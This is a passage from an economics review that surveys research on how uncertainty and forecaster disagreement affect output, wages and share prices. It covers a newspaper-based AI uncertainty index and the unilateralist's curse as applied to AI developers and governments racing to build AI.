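Uncertainty also makes borrowing more expensive, because investors demand a higher *risk premium* (extra return for bearing risk) and banks become less willing to lend. *The cost of not knowing* (Andersson, Bobasu and colleagues, 2026), a review for the European Central Bank, describes how this compounds the first effect, since a firm that might have invested despite its doubts must now pay more for a loan.

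Other effects work in the opposite direction. A firm that can expand when prices are high and shrink when they are low may earn more on average if prices vary. In lecture slides, Bloom lists this effect and growth options as reasons uncertainty might raise activity, and calls the overall effect theoretically ambiguous.

### The size and timing of the effects

In Bloom's US data, industrial production falls by about 1% within four months of a jump in stock-market volatility. Production then recovers and rises above trend from about the seventh month. The model produces a similar path, with output down 1% to 2% after about three months and back to trend after about six.

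Basu and Bundick find a smaller and slower effect. After a typical uncertainty shock, American output falls by about 0.2%, reaching its low point after about a year, and investment falls by roughly twice as much. The effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero after about three years.

Much of the difference between the results comes from the size of the shocks. Bloom's jumps roughly double volatility, while Basu and Bundick's typical shock raises it by 15%. On the logarithmic scale Basu and Bundick use, a doubling is about five times as large as their typical shock, so it would imply a fall in output of about 1%. The comparison is rough because Bloom measures industrial production, which is only part of total output.

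The match between Basu and Bundick's model and the data has also been disputed. De Groot, Richter and Throckmorton (2017) showed in a comment that the model's response grows without limit as one parameter approaches 1. That parameter measures how willing households are to shift consumption between periods, and Basu and Bundick set it close to 1. Basu and Bundick (2018) replied that a version without this feature leads to the same conclusions. The dispute is about the model, so it does not affect the 0.2% fall they estimated from the data.

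### News about the average and the spread arrives together

Bloom notes that all of his 17 shocks probably changed the average forecast as well as its spread. A war, for example, makes the future harder to predict and a bad outcome more likely. If output falls afterwards, either change may be the cause.

The timing of the fall in output helps somewhat to distinguish an uncertainty shock from a drop in average business conditions. In Bloom's simulations, output declines slowly and stays low after a 2% drop in the average, but falls quickly and rebounds after a pure uncertainty shock. The two look alike in the first few months, and the contrast also depends on how long each shock lasts. Bloom expects a lasting rise in uncertainty to affect investment and employment much as a lasting fall in the average would.

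Most researchers try to separate the two with a *vector autoregression* (VAR), a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them. Each month's prediction errors are that month's surprises. If volatility is unexpectedly high and output unexpectedly low in the same month, the equations alone cannot show which caused which.

One solution is to list the variables in order and assume that a surprise in one can immediately affect those later in the list, but can affect earlier ones only after a delay. Bloom puts share prices first and volatility second, followed by interest rates, wages, consumer prices, hours, employment and industrial production. Any surprise that moves both share prices and volatility then counts as news about share prices. This filters out some bad news about average profits, but it may also remove part of the effect of uncertainty, since investors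 who dislike uncertainty will pay less for shares when it rises.

Basu and Bundick put volatility first, so bad news about profits that raises volatility in the same quarter counts as an uncertainty shock. They defend this order with their model, in which level shocks hardly change expected volatility. When they applied the method to 10,000 artificial datasets generated by the model, it usually recovered the true effects. This shows that the method works if the model is right, but not whether it would work in an economy where recessions make the future harder to predict. More reassuringly, output, consumption, investment and hours still fall together in the real data when volatility is put last.

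An *external instrument* removes the need to order the variables. It is a variable from outside the VAR that is related to uncertainty shocks but not to any other shock in the same period. Researchers can estimate the effect of uncertainty from the surprises that move with the instrument.

Andersson and colleagues use unexpected movements in the price of gold as an instrument for uncertainty, because investors buy gold when uncertainty suddenly rises. They estimate that a typical rise in uncertainty about economic policy lowers euro area output by about 1% at its low point. The instrument has only 21 observations between 2000 and 2025, and some come from the global financial crisis. Investors may have bought gold then because they expected a deep recession, which would be a change in average expected output rather than in uncertainty.

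### Using dated events to isolate uncertainty

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026) built an index from 7.87 million articles in four American newspapers, based on the share that discuss uncertainty about climate policy. They then identified 146 events that changed this uncertainty for mainly political, ideological or climate-related reasons, such as American decisions to leave or rejoin the Paris Agreement.

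For each event, the researchers measured how much newspaper coverage exceeded what readers could have expected. Some events pointed to stricter policy and others to looser policy, so they could estimate how much of the coverage reflected a change in strictness and remove that part. They used the remainder as an instrument in a vector autoregression (VAR). If every event had pointed to stricter policy, separating the effect of uncertainty from the effect of strictness would have been much harder.

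A 50% rise in the index, about as large as the increase over the 2016–2020 election cycle, lowers output by 0.5% and private investment by almost 2%, and raises unemployment by 0.2 percentage points. Public investment hardly changes, which suggests that the shock does not simply reflect new climate policies. Controlling for an index of climate policy news also leaves the results almost the same.

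Climate policy uncertainty raises consumer prices by about 0.2%, whereas general economic policy uncertainty tends to lower them. Central banks therefore cut interest rates in response to general policy uncertainty but not climate policy uncertainty. Investment falls in most industries but rises at first in mining, oil and gas, and utilities, perhaps because companies hurry to finish projects before stricter rules arrive. Uncertainty about AI could have different effects again, so an estimate for general uncertainty may be a poor guide to them.

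### Whether uncertainty causes the damage

Uncertainty is high in recessions, but the recession may be causing the uncertainty. When banks fail and sales collapse, nobody knows how long the crisis will last. Andersson and colleagues describe the 2008–09 financial crisis this way, with a financial shock coming first and uncertainty making it worse.

Ludvigson, Ma and Ng (2021) separated uncertainty about financial markets from uncertainty about the wider economy. *When Does Uncertainty Become Expansionary?* (Himounet, Serranito and Vauday, 2026) reports their finding that financial uncertainty is closely associated with recessions, while certain other uncertainty shocks raise activity. A kind of uncertainty that is high in recessions but does not reduce output is more likely to be a response to the recession than its cause. But Himounet and colleagues doubt that these other shocks raise activity.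 In earlier work, Himounet and others suggested that this result came from assumptions about particular events, which picked up the recoveries that follow recessions.

Another challenge is to distinguish the effects of expecting turbulence from those of going through it. Berger, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2020) separated stock market volatility that had already occurred from news about future volatility. According to *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues, 2023), they found that news about future volatility, which is closer to what economists mean by uncertainty, does not harm the economy. This suggests that the damage comes with the turbulence itself.

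Bloom used his model to simulate the expectation of turbulence separately from turbulence itself. When firms expected turbulence that never came, their employment fell and then recovered. When firms went through turbulence they hadn't expected, their employment rose temporarily, because more of them were close to the point of hiring than to the point of firing.

Turbulence in Bloom's simulation may differ from turbulence in real stock markets. Good and bad surprises are equally likely in the simulation, but the most volatile months in real markets often include crashes, so past volatility may contain bad news about the average. If it does, Berger, Dew-Becker and Giglio's result doesn't show that turbulence would be harmful with the average held fixed. The result still counts against the claim that a wider forecast alone causes a recession.

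For AI, this is the difference between a wide range of possible capabilities in 2030 and a sudden jump in capability this year. The jump may cause harm by making existing skills and business plans obsolete, while the range might have little effect until one of its extremes occurs.

### Shared uncertainty and disagreement

Gambetti and colleagues ask whether uncertainty has different effects when people disagree. In their model, each person receives a signal about the economy that combines the true shock with private noise. Forecast errors can grow because the true shocks become larger, which makes people more likely to agree, or because the noise increases, which makes them more likely to disagree.

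Suppose the true shock is one unit of good news and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. About 84% of people receive a positive signal and 16% a negative one. Doubling the shock to two units raises the positive share to 98%, while doubling the noise instead lowers it to 69%. When measured uncertainty rises, a researcher can therefore check whether disagreement falls (which the paper calls *agreed uncertainty*) or rises (*disagreed uncertainty*).

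The researchers measured disagreement with five questions from a monthly survey of American consumers, such as whether business conditions will be better or worse in a year. For each question, the index is

disagreement = 1 − |b − w| / 100

where b is the percentage who give the optimistic answer and w the percentage who give the pessimistic one. If everyone is optimistic, the index is 0, and if half are optimistic and half pessimistic, it is 1. It is also 1 if 5% are optimistic, 5% are pessimistic and everyone else expects no change, although these people mostly agree. The researchers got similar results with two measures that include the middle answers.

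An analysis of data from 1978 to 2020 found that agreed uncertainty causes large falls in industrial production and employment, and that both are still depressed five years later. After a rise in disagreed uncertainty, both increase slightly for a time. A smaller shock does not seem to explain the lack of harm, since measured uncertainty rises more and stays high longer when the uncertainty is disagreed.

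The survey covers ordinary consumers, and the result may not extend to experts. The contrast is clear when the researchers measure disagreement among people with only a high-school education or among people aged 55 and over. It largely disappears when they measure it among people who attended college, who are probably more like professional forecasters. In addition, Bloom found that professional forecasters disagree more about economic growth when the stock market is volatile, whereas consumers disagree less.

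### When uncertainty raises activity

Himounet and colleagues tested whether the effect of uncertainty depends on its source. They combined 16 US measures of uncertainty from 1990 to 2024 into two statistical factors, one for the overall level of uncertainty and one that distinguishes financial from non-financial sources. They estimated the effects separately for periods of low, moderate and high uncertainty.

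Financial uncertainty reduced industrial production and employment, as in most earlier work. Non-financial uncertainty raised both when overall uncertainty was moderate or high, but had no significant effect when overall uncertainty was low. Because the second factor contrasts the two sources, some of this increase might come from an accompanying fall in financial uncertainty.

Research spending is one possible explanation. Himounet and colleagues cite a model by Crouzet and Eberly in which a firm can find out whether a research project is valuable only by doing the research, not by waiting. Greater uncertainty can then lead the firm to invest sooner. The same reasoning applies to the pilot data centre in the previous section.

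Another explanation is that the effect of uncertainty depends on which side of the forecast widens. Forni and others, as described by Himounet and colleagues, measure upside uncertainty as the distance from the median growth forecast to the 90th percentile, and downside uncertainty as the distance to the 10th. They find that downside uncertainty reduces economic activity, while upside uncertainty raises it modestly. Widening only one side also changes the average, so these results do not isolate the effect of greater uncertainty around an unchanged average.

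The result is recent, and the paper leaves open which of these explanations is right. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that uncertainty about AI would reduce investment. Uncertainty about what AI will be able to do is non-financial in origin, but it could become financial if investors have borrowed heavily to build data centres and begin to fear that they won't get their money back.

### Disagreement among AI forecasters as a shock

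In both Bloom's model and Basu and Bundick's, σ is the spread of future shocks, and everyone knows σ and shares the same forecast. Neither model includes disagreement, so they don't support treating a rise in disagreement among AI forecasters as a rise in σ.

Disagreement could instead be modeled as private noise, as Gambetti and colleagues do. Modeling it as a higher σ implies that investment and employment fall, but the consumer data suggest that disagreed uncertainty has no such effect. Nobody has shown which result holds for disagreement among AI experts. That disagreement may also have little effect on the economy unless the people who invest and hire pay attention to it.

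A shock is also an unexpected change. The nine-year gap between the three groups' median dates for eight-hour software tasks is wide, but if it is just as wide next year, there has been no shock. Bloom used 46 years of monthly data to identify unusual jumps. Surveys of AI forecasters are much less frequent and their questions often change, so it is hard to tell how much disagreement is normal.

Uncertainty about AI may also last much longer than the shocks in these models. In Bloom's model, a permanent difference in uncertainty makes firms more cautious than a temporary one, and it would not bring the quick rebound that follows when uncertainty fades. But Andersson and colleagues suggest that firms may adapt to lasting uncertainty by making their operations more flexible. A model with a two-month half-life cannot show which effect would be larger.

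The method Gavriilidis and colleagues used for climate policy could provide a better test. Researchers would need a list of dated events, such as model releases and benchmark results, and forecasts from just before and just after each one. Some events would have to raise expected capability and others lower it, so that researchers could remove this effect and isolate the change in spread. The first of the AI Futures Project's two 2026 updates would mostly count as news about the central forecast, while the second is closer to what the test requires.

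Even a reliable estimate of how uncertainty affects investment would not show whether AI had become more dangerous. Economists count a fall in investment as a loss, but a fall that delays a dangerous capability until safeguards are ready could reduce expected harm.

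## Estimates of the economic effect of uncertainty about AI

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) estimated how uncertainty about AI affects the American economy, which he believes nobody had done before. He published the paper in February and revised his estimates in an August policy brief. According to the brief, a typical unexpected rise in uncertainty about AI immediately lowers average hourly wages by about 0.1%, hours worked by nearly 0.2% and share prices by about 0.3%. Employment and industrial production hardly change. Someone who works 35 hours a week for $30 an hour would lose 3 cents an hour and about four minutes of work a week.

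### A newspaper index of AI uncertainty

Nobody can observe uncertainty directly, so Reyes inferred it from newspapers. He started with about 34,000 articles that the news database Factiva labels as about AI, and kept those from 20 news outlets in the United States, Britain and the euro area. He left out opinion columns, interviews, press releases and other items that seldom contain original economic reporting. An article counts towards his index if it contains at least one term from each of three lists: AI terms such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", economic terms such as "wage" or "growth", and uncertainty terms such as "unpredictable" or "volatile".

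For each month, Reyes divides the number of qualifying articles in each outlet by the total number that the outlet published. He then divides this share by its standard deviation between 2016 and 2022, so that outlets with erratic coverage don't dominate, and averages the results. The index has a mean of 100 over those years. A month with no qualifying articles has a value of zero in the published data, Reyes's *AI Uncertainty (AIU) Index*, although people may still have been uncertain.

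The index jumped in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It jumped again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheaper rival to the leading American models. It hardly moved at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when other measures of uncertainty rose sharply.

Reyes compares the index with four established measures. Its correlation is 0.2 with an index of uncertainty about economic policy, −0.1 with each of two measures of expected stock-market volatility, and −0.2 with a measure of how hard the wider economy is to predict. The established measures correlate with one another at between 0.4 and 1.0. Reyes concludes that uncertainty about AI is a distinct kind of uncertainty.

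### Separating uncertainty from optimism

Reyes estimated the effects with a vector autoregression on monthly US data from January 2016 to April 2025. Its six variables are the index, share prices, wages, hours, employment and industrial production. Share prices rose when he treated every surprise in the index as an uncertainty shock. In the February paper, they also rose by about 0.6% when he used only months when the index was in its top 5%.

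Uncertainty alone would usually lower share prices. But an article about GPT-4 that predicted large productivity gains and mentioned risks to jobs would raise the index while investors who expected higher profits bought shares. The index therefore mixes news about the average effect of AI with news about the spread of possible effects.

Reyes separated the two in two steps. He first built a second index in the same way but without the uncertainty terms, so that it measures all coverage of AI and the economy. He then estimated how the two indices usually move together:

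uncertainty index = 4.68 + 0.93 × general index + remainder

If the general index is at 200, the formula predicts an uncertainty index of about 191. If the uncertainty index is actually 200, the remainder is about 9, which means that newspapers used words such as "unpredictable" unusually often for the amount they wrote about AI.

The August brief adds the second step, which follows Gavriilidis and colleagues' work on climate policy. Reyes keeps the remainder only in months with a dated AI event, such as a major model release, a new regulation or a labour dispute. He uses the result as an external instrument for uncertainty about AI.

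With this instrument, greater uncertainty about AI is estimated to lower share prices, whereas the raw index would suggest that it raises them. This change of sign is the clearest evidence that the separation matters, but it doesn't show that the separation is complete.

General coverage explains 99% of the variation in the uncertainty index, so the index mostly measures how much newspapers write about AI and the economy. Its weak correlation with the established measures may show only that editors don't publish more about AI when the stock market is volatile. The estimated effects of uncertainty depend on the remaining 1%, some of which must be noise from counting words. In the February version, the instrument only just passed the usual test of whether it tracks surprises in the index closely enough, scoring 10.3 against a threshold of 10.

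### What changed between February and August

The table compares the two sets of estimates. The last two columns show what percentage of the variance in the model's two-year-ahead forecast errors the shocks explain for each variable.

| Variable | Immediate effect, February | Immediate effect, August | Variance explained, February | Variance explained, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | −0.1% | −0.1% | 27.8% | 21.8% |
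| Hours worked | −0.2% | −0.2% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Share prices | −1.1% | −0.3% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Employment | −0.1% | Close to zero | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Industrial production | −0.2% | Slight fall | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A shock that moves wages by only 0.1% can explain more than a fifth of the variance because its effect lasts and new shocks keep occurring. If each monthly shock typically moved wages up or down by 0.1% permanently, two years of shocks would typically move them by about 0.5% (0.1% times the square root of 24). Hours recover after about ten months, but wages remain lower throughout the period estimated.

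The largest difference between the versions is in share prices. In the February version, they fell by 1.1% and stayed lower for all 36 months that Reyes examined, and he presented this lasting fall as a main finding. In the August version, the fall was about a quarter as large, and prices then moved back towards their previous path. Much of the February result may therefore have come from months in which newspapers wrote unusually often about uncertainty even though no major AI event had occurred. The results for wages and hours changed much less, which makes them more credible, but both versions use the same newspapers and 112 months.

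### The automation threat

More familiar kinds of uncertainty affect the economy differently. When Reyes replaced his index with each of the four established measures, he found that employment and industrial production fell markedly and then recovered. Firms that postpone hiring while they wait for better information would produce this pattern, but not a lasting fall in wages with little change in employment.

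Reyes attributes the fall in wages to the threat of automation, drawing on work by the economists Leduc and Liu. They argue that a firm that could replace its workers has a stronger bargaining position even if it never replaces them.

An example shows how spread alone could have this effect. Suppose a worker produces $40 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and the firm earns nothing if the two can't agree. They gain $20 by agreeing, and if they split it equally, the wage is $30. Now suppose the firm could try to replace the worker with AI, which is equally likely to earn the firm $8 an hour or lose it $8. The firm would use the AI only in the good case, so this option is worth $4 an hour on average. The gain from agreeing falls to $16, and an equal split gives a wage of $28. If the AI were instead certain to earn the firm nothing, the average return on automation would still be zero, but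 the option would be worthless and the wage would be $30.

However, a higher expected return would also lower the wage. If the AI were certain to earn the firm $4 an hour, the wage would again be $28. A fall in wages therefore can't show whether people have become less sure about AI or now expect more from it.

The wage cut in this example is also a transfer, because the firm gains what the worker loses. An assessor who added up losses across society would count it as a harm only if a dollar matters more to workers than to the owners of firms. The fall in hours would count as a harm because it reduces what people produce.

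Reyes attributes the fall in hours to the cost of hiring and training, since a firm that has already paid these costs will cut a worker's hours before it cuts the job. In the brief, he argues that the wage effect persists because each advance in AI raises new questions about what will come next, whereas an election settles who will govern.

The results for separate industries fit the automation-threat explanation less well, because it implies that wages should fall most where AI can do most of the work. In the February paper, wages tended to do better in industries more exposed to AI, with a correlation of 0.79 between exposure and the change in wages across eight industries. Six months after a shock, wages had risen by about 0.06% in financial activities, which are highly exposed, and had fallen by about 0.11% in manufacturing.

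Reyes points out that average pay in finance can rise if firms cut low-paid jobs and keep the better-paid ones. Employment in finance did fall, so this is possible. The correlation also comes from only eight industries and is much weaker after a year. Data on the pay of individual workers who keep their jobs would be a better test, because changes in who is employed would not affect the result.

### Does the index measure uncertainty?

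The list of AI terms includes the names of companies such as Amazon and Apple, but this probably adds few unrelated articles, because Factiva has already labelled every article in the sample as being about AI. Including these names does mean that the list excludes few articles.

The stem "risk" in the list of uncertainty terms is a more serious problem, since journalists often use the word for something bad rather than something unpredictable. An article about the risk of mass layoffs may make readers more pessimistic without making them less certain. The paper also prints two versions of the word lists, and the longer one includes "fear", "worry" and "concern". Reyes writes that his shock captures "adverse assessments" of job losses, regulation and disruption to industries. If so, at least part of the shock is bad news about AI's expected effects.

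Neither of his two steps removes this kind of bad news. The first removes the amount of AI coverage, which can be high in good times or bad, and the second removes months without AI events. Gavriilidis and colleagues also corrected for whether events pointed to stricter or looser policy, and AI events would need similar treatment. For example, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell sharply after DeepSeek released R1. Investors may have become less sure of Nvidia's profits, or they may have expected lower profits because cheaper models might need fewer of its chips.

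A language model might measure uncertainty better than a list of words. Ghomi and Hurtado's *RAUI* used one to grade how much uncertainty each article in Spanish newspapers expresses, and built indicators for ten topics. The same method could grade optimism and pessimism separately, so researchers could control for the tone of AI coverage.

The Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), which published the February paper, describes Reyes's index on its page *AI Uncertainty Index* as a measure of uncertainty about AI's potential economic effects. That includes uncertainty about regulation, adoption and who will gain or lose. Even a perfect version of the index would therefore not measure the spread of capability forecasts. Its jump after the 2023 executive order could have happened without any change in forecasts of AI capability. The survey by Karger and colleagues showed that economists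 can be very unsure about economic effects even when they assume a particular level of AI progress.

### A short and unusual period

The remainder used to identify the shocks was fairly stable until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so most of the useful variation comes from the last 30 months of the sample. But Reyes traces the effects of a shock for 36 months, which means the estimated wage effect in the later months relies heavily on the model's extrapolation.

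Wage growth was also slowing in those 30 months as the post-pandemic labour shortage eased, and the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates quickly to bring down inflation. Reyes left inflation and interest rates out of his model to keep the focus on broader economic variables. He adjusted for the extreme volatility of the first months of the pandemic, but his estimate of the effect of AI uncertainty could still include some of the later slowdown in wage growth that had other causes.

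The results don't seem to depend on a few unusual months. The largest surprises in the index came in May 2023 and January 2025, and Reyes found similar effects on the economy after excluding them. This check would not detect a slow change that affected the whole period.

The margins of error are also wide. Reyes reports 68% confidence bands, which cover about one standard error on either side of an estimate. If the true effect were zero, such a band would exclude zero about one time in three. The more common 95% bands would be about twice as wide.

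One of the February paper's own tests shows that its evidence for immediate effects is weak. Reyes compared the instrument with each month's surprises in the other variables and took the lack of clear relationships as a sign that the instrument was not picking up other shocks. But his method calculates the immediate effects from these same relationships, so weak relationships also mean weak evidence of any immediate effect. Only the relationship with hours was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the one with wages was no stronger than chance would often produce. The wage effect in that version therefore depends mainly on the model's projection of wages after the shock. The August version uses a different instrument, which may have a stronger relationship with wages.

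### Uncertainty and the choice of career

Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, models the average effect of AI and the uncertainty around it separately. In this draft paper, risk-averse people choose among 14 options, such as studying law, learning a manual trade or having no particular training. They value the future wage in each field at

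Ω = E[w] − (ρ/2)σ²

Here w is the logarithm of the wage, σ² is its variance, and ρ, which Palazzo sets at 2, measures risk aversion. If the standard deviation of w is 0.3, people treat the field as if it were certain to pay about 9% less than the central forecast.

Palazzo estimates the average effect of AI from changes in official US employment projections between 2021 and 2024. He bases the uncertainty on the gap between the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do in theory and the share it does now. He uses half this gap as the standard deviation, then rescales it. For example, if AI could do 80% of the tasks but does 20%, the standard deviation before rescaling is 30 percentage points.

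The projections imply that AI will raise demand for architects. The model predicts that more people would train in architecture if there were no uncertainty, but that with uncertainty, employment in the field falls 4% below its pre-AI level, because architecture has the widest gap of any field. Expected wages in uncertain fields rise because fewer people enter them.

This last prediction and Reyes's finding that uncertainty lowers wages could both be right. The people in Palazzo's model can avoid an uncertain field before they train for it, whereas most of the workers in Reyes's data already have jobs and have to bargain with their employers. Wages could therefore fall soon after a shock, and a shortage of trained workers could follow years later.

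Palazzo's figures come from simulations, not observed behavior. He rescales the uncertainty so that people would on average give up 10% of their wage to avoid it, and this assumption largely determines the size of the results. If they would give up 15% instead, the largest fall in employment is about 7%. The gap in tasks is also a doubtful measure of uncertainty. Someone certain that AI would take over all the remaining tasks within five years would face the same gap today but no uncertainty.

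### AI news and share returns

Investors may also demand a higher return for holding shares that do badly when uncertainty about AI rises. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to measure news about four kinds of AI risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only the misinformation measure reliably helped explain differences in returns. Shares that responded most positively to unexpected increases in that measure earned about 0.5% a month more than those that responded least, after adjustment for standard risk factors.

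The peaks in this measure mostly reflect news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen infers that the measure rises when policy becomes clearer and uncertainty falls. On this reading, the extra return compensates investors for holding shares that do poorly when AI policy is unclear.

Shen chose this interpretation after seeing which articles produced the peaks, and it conflicts with Reyes's reading of similar events. Reyes treats the October 2023 executive order as a source of uncertainty about AI regulation, while Shen treats executive orders as a source of clarity. An order could do both by settling that there will be rules while leaving their effects unclear. Newspaper coverage shows that something important happened, but researchers need other evidence to tell whether people's forecasts became wider or narrower.

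### The missing estimate

Forecasts made before and after each event could provide that evidence, but no study appears to use the spread of AI capability forecasts, or disagreement among forecasters, as the shock. The size of the economic effect of such a shock is therefore unknown, and Reyes's estimates are a poor substitute because they concern a different kind of uncertainty.

A first step would be to check whether Reyes's index rises when capability forecasts widen. Surveys are too infrequent for this, but Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts at any time, so its AI questions might provide monthly figures. If the index rose mainly when the average forecast moved, that would suggest his shocks still contain news about expected capability.

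## When developers, investors and governments act on different forecasts

Disagreement between forecasts is a sign that the future is hard to predict, but it can also cause harm. If any one of several developers can release a dangerous system, the developer with the most favourable estimate of the consequences decides for everyone. The more the developers disagree, the further that estimate is likely to be from the average.

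### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everybody. Any one of them can take a step that affects everybody, and will do so if they judge its value to be positive. Their estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent random error. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who mistakenly thinks it worthwhile.

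For example, in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants devastated farmland across the country.

Let V be the true value of the step, N the number of people who could take it, and F the cumulative distribution of their errors, meaning that F(x) is the chance of an error below x. One person wrongly judges a harmful step to be worthwhile with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of them does so is

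P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose five AI developers are each deciding whether to publish the parameters of a powerful model. The true value of publishing is −1, and the errors in their estimates of that value follow a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of each error | Chance that a given developer publishes | Chance that at least one of five publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% |
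| 2 | 31% | 84% |

In the table, developers become less accurate as well as disagreeing more as the errors grow. To isolate the effect of disagreement, we can keep the standard deviation of each developer's error at 1 and let the developers share part of that error, perhaps because they rely on the same safety tests. If they share half the variance, the chance that someone publishes falls from 58% to 41%. If they share all of it, they always agree and the chance is 16%, the same as for a single developer. Each developer is equally accurate in all three cases, so disagreement accounts for the whole difference between 16% and 58%.

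This is a case of the weak claim. An assessor can include the effect in expected harm by modelling the five decisions separately, but would miss it if they pooled the developers' estimates into one distribution.

A developer might publish because it expects the model to be too weak to be dangerous, or because it expects a very capable model to bring large benefits. The most favourable estimate therefore does not necessarily come from the developer who expects the most capable AI.

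### Optimists and share prices

The economist Edward Miller made a similar argument about the stock market in 1977. According to the summary in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981), he argued that a share's price reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority of potential investors.

For example, suppose investors' valuations of a share are spread evenly between $80 and $120, and the most optimistic quarter of them can buy all the shares. The price will settle at $110, the lowest valuation in that quarter. If valuations instead range from $60 to $140, the price will be $120, although the average valuation is still $100. If the share turns out to be worth $100, buyers lose 9% in the first case and 17% in the second.

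Pessimists could bring the price down by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. When this is too expensive, they can only stay out of the market. *Limited Arbitrage, Segmentation, and Investor Heterogeneity* (2021) compares Miller's market to an auction with a *winner's curse*, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth. Bostrom and colleagues note that their problem has the same structure.

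Disagreement raises the price in this example because a minority of investors can hold all the shares. If it took three quarters of the investors to hold them, the price would be $90 with the narrower range of valuations and $80 with the wider one.

Diether, Malloy and Scherbina (2001), in *Differences of Opinion and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, tested Miller's argument on American shares from 1983 to 2000. Each month they sorted shares into five groups by how much analysts disagreed about each company's earnings, and measured the groups' returns over the following month. The shares with the most disagreement earned an average of 0.69% a month and those with the least earned 1.48%, a gap of about 9.5 percentage points a year.

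This result is hard to explain if analysts' disagreement simply measures risk, because investors would then demand a higher return for holding the shares analysts disagree about. By the usual measures, these shares did look riskier, with more volatile prices and earnings and greater sensitivity to movements in the whole market. Yet they earned less, as Miller's argument predicts. On this view, disagreement harms investors because the optimists among them pay too much.

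The effect was largest for small companies, whose shares are usually harder to sell short. It was not statistically significant for the largest two fifths, and after 1991 it was significant only for the smallest fifth. Diether and colleagues suggest this was because short selling had become cheaper and information about companies easier to get.

Disagreement can also distort the average forecast. Analysts would often rather stop covering a company than publish a pessimistic forecast, partly because its managers may stop talking to them. If every analyst more than one standard deviation below the true average stays silent, the published average is about 0.29 standard deviations too high. More disagreement would then raise the published average, which would look like a rise in expected earnings even if the true average stayed the same. Surveys of AI forecasters could be biased in a similar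 way if people with certain views are less likely to respond.

*Forecast Dispersion and the Cross Section of Expected Returns* (Johnson, 2004) explains the low returns without assuming limits on short selling or irrational investors. When a company has debt, its shareholders keep the gains if it does well but share the losses with its lenders if it fails. Uncertainty about that company alone therefore makes its shares more valuable today and lowers their expected return. Johnson reports that the data support his model's main prediction, but says both explanations could be partly right. In his account too, disagreement reflects a kind of uncertainty that investors do not demand extra return for bearing.

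Investors may still demand compensation for exposure to disagreement across the whole market. David and Farhat (2026), in *When Is the Price of Analysts’ Disagreement Risk Positive?*, measured how sensitive each share's return was to overall disagreement among analysts. More sensitive shares earned higher returns in months when disagreement was unusually high and lower returns when it was unusually low. Months of low disagreement were concentrated before 2000, which may be why older studies tended to find a negative relationship.

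If Miller's argument applies to AI companies, disagreement about AI could make it cheaper for them to raise money and so speed up AI development. The effect should be strongest for unlisted companies, whose shares investors can rarely sell short. Nobody appears to have tested this, and Diether and colleagues' results suggest that the effect would be weak for the largest listed companies.

### Does disagreement lead to racing?

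According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI progress, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. This general argument doesn't separate the effect of disagreement between forecasts from the effect of a more optimistic average forecast.

Some AI leaders have given reasons for building AI that resemble the unilateralist's curse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google, whose systems he considered misaligned. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that releasing AI in stages helps society adapt, and that AGI developed under American leadership is the only protection against authoritarian alternatives. The paper concludes that such leaders justify moving faster by claiming to be better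 at safety than their rivals. They can't all be right, but their public statements are weak evidence that honest disagreement drives them, because they also stand to gain money and influence, whereas the people in Bostrom and colleagues' model of the curse care only about the common good.

Developers might also race without disagreeing about anything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced. The paper rejects this description, arguing that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes a country's rivals more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two states racing to AGI under uncertainty about technical progress, but that uncertainty does not affect the thresholds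 at which they race.

There is some experimental evidence that competition matters more than attitudes to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their choices depended on their position in the race and on events in earlier rounds. Once the researchers accounted for these, participants' separately measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices. These analyses were exploratory. The researchers also set the level of risk themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when people forecast that risk differently.

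Disagreement could still start a race that competition then sustains. Suppose a government would gain $100 billion by racing alone and lose $300 billion if it fell behind a rival that raced, and a disaster would cost it $1 trillion. It will race alone if it thinks this adds less than a 10% chance of disaster, and it will join a rival's race if it thinks joining adds less than 30%. If two governments both estimate 15%, neither has reason to start. If one estimates 5% and the other 25%, the average is still 15%, but the first government starts a race and the second joins it. An observer might conclude that the second government was unconcerned about the danger, when it joined only because it was afraid of being left behind.

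### Delay in regulation

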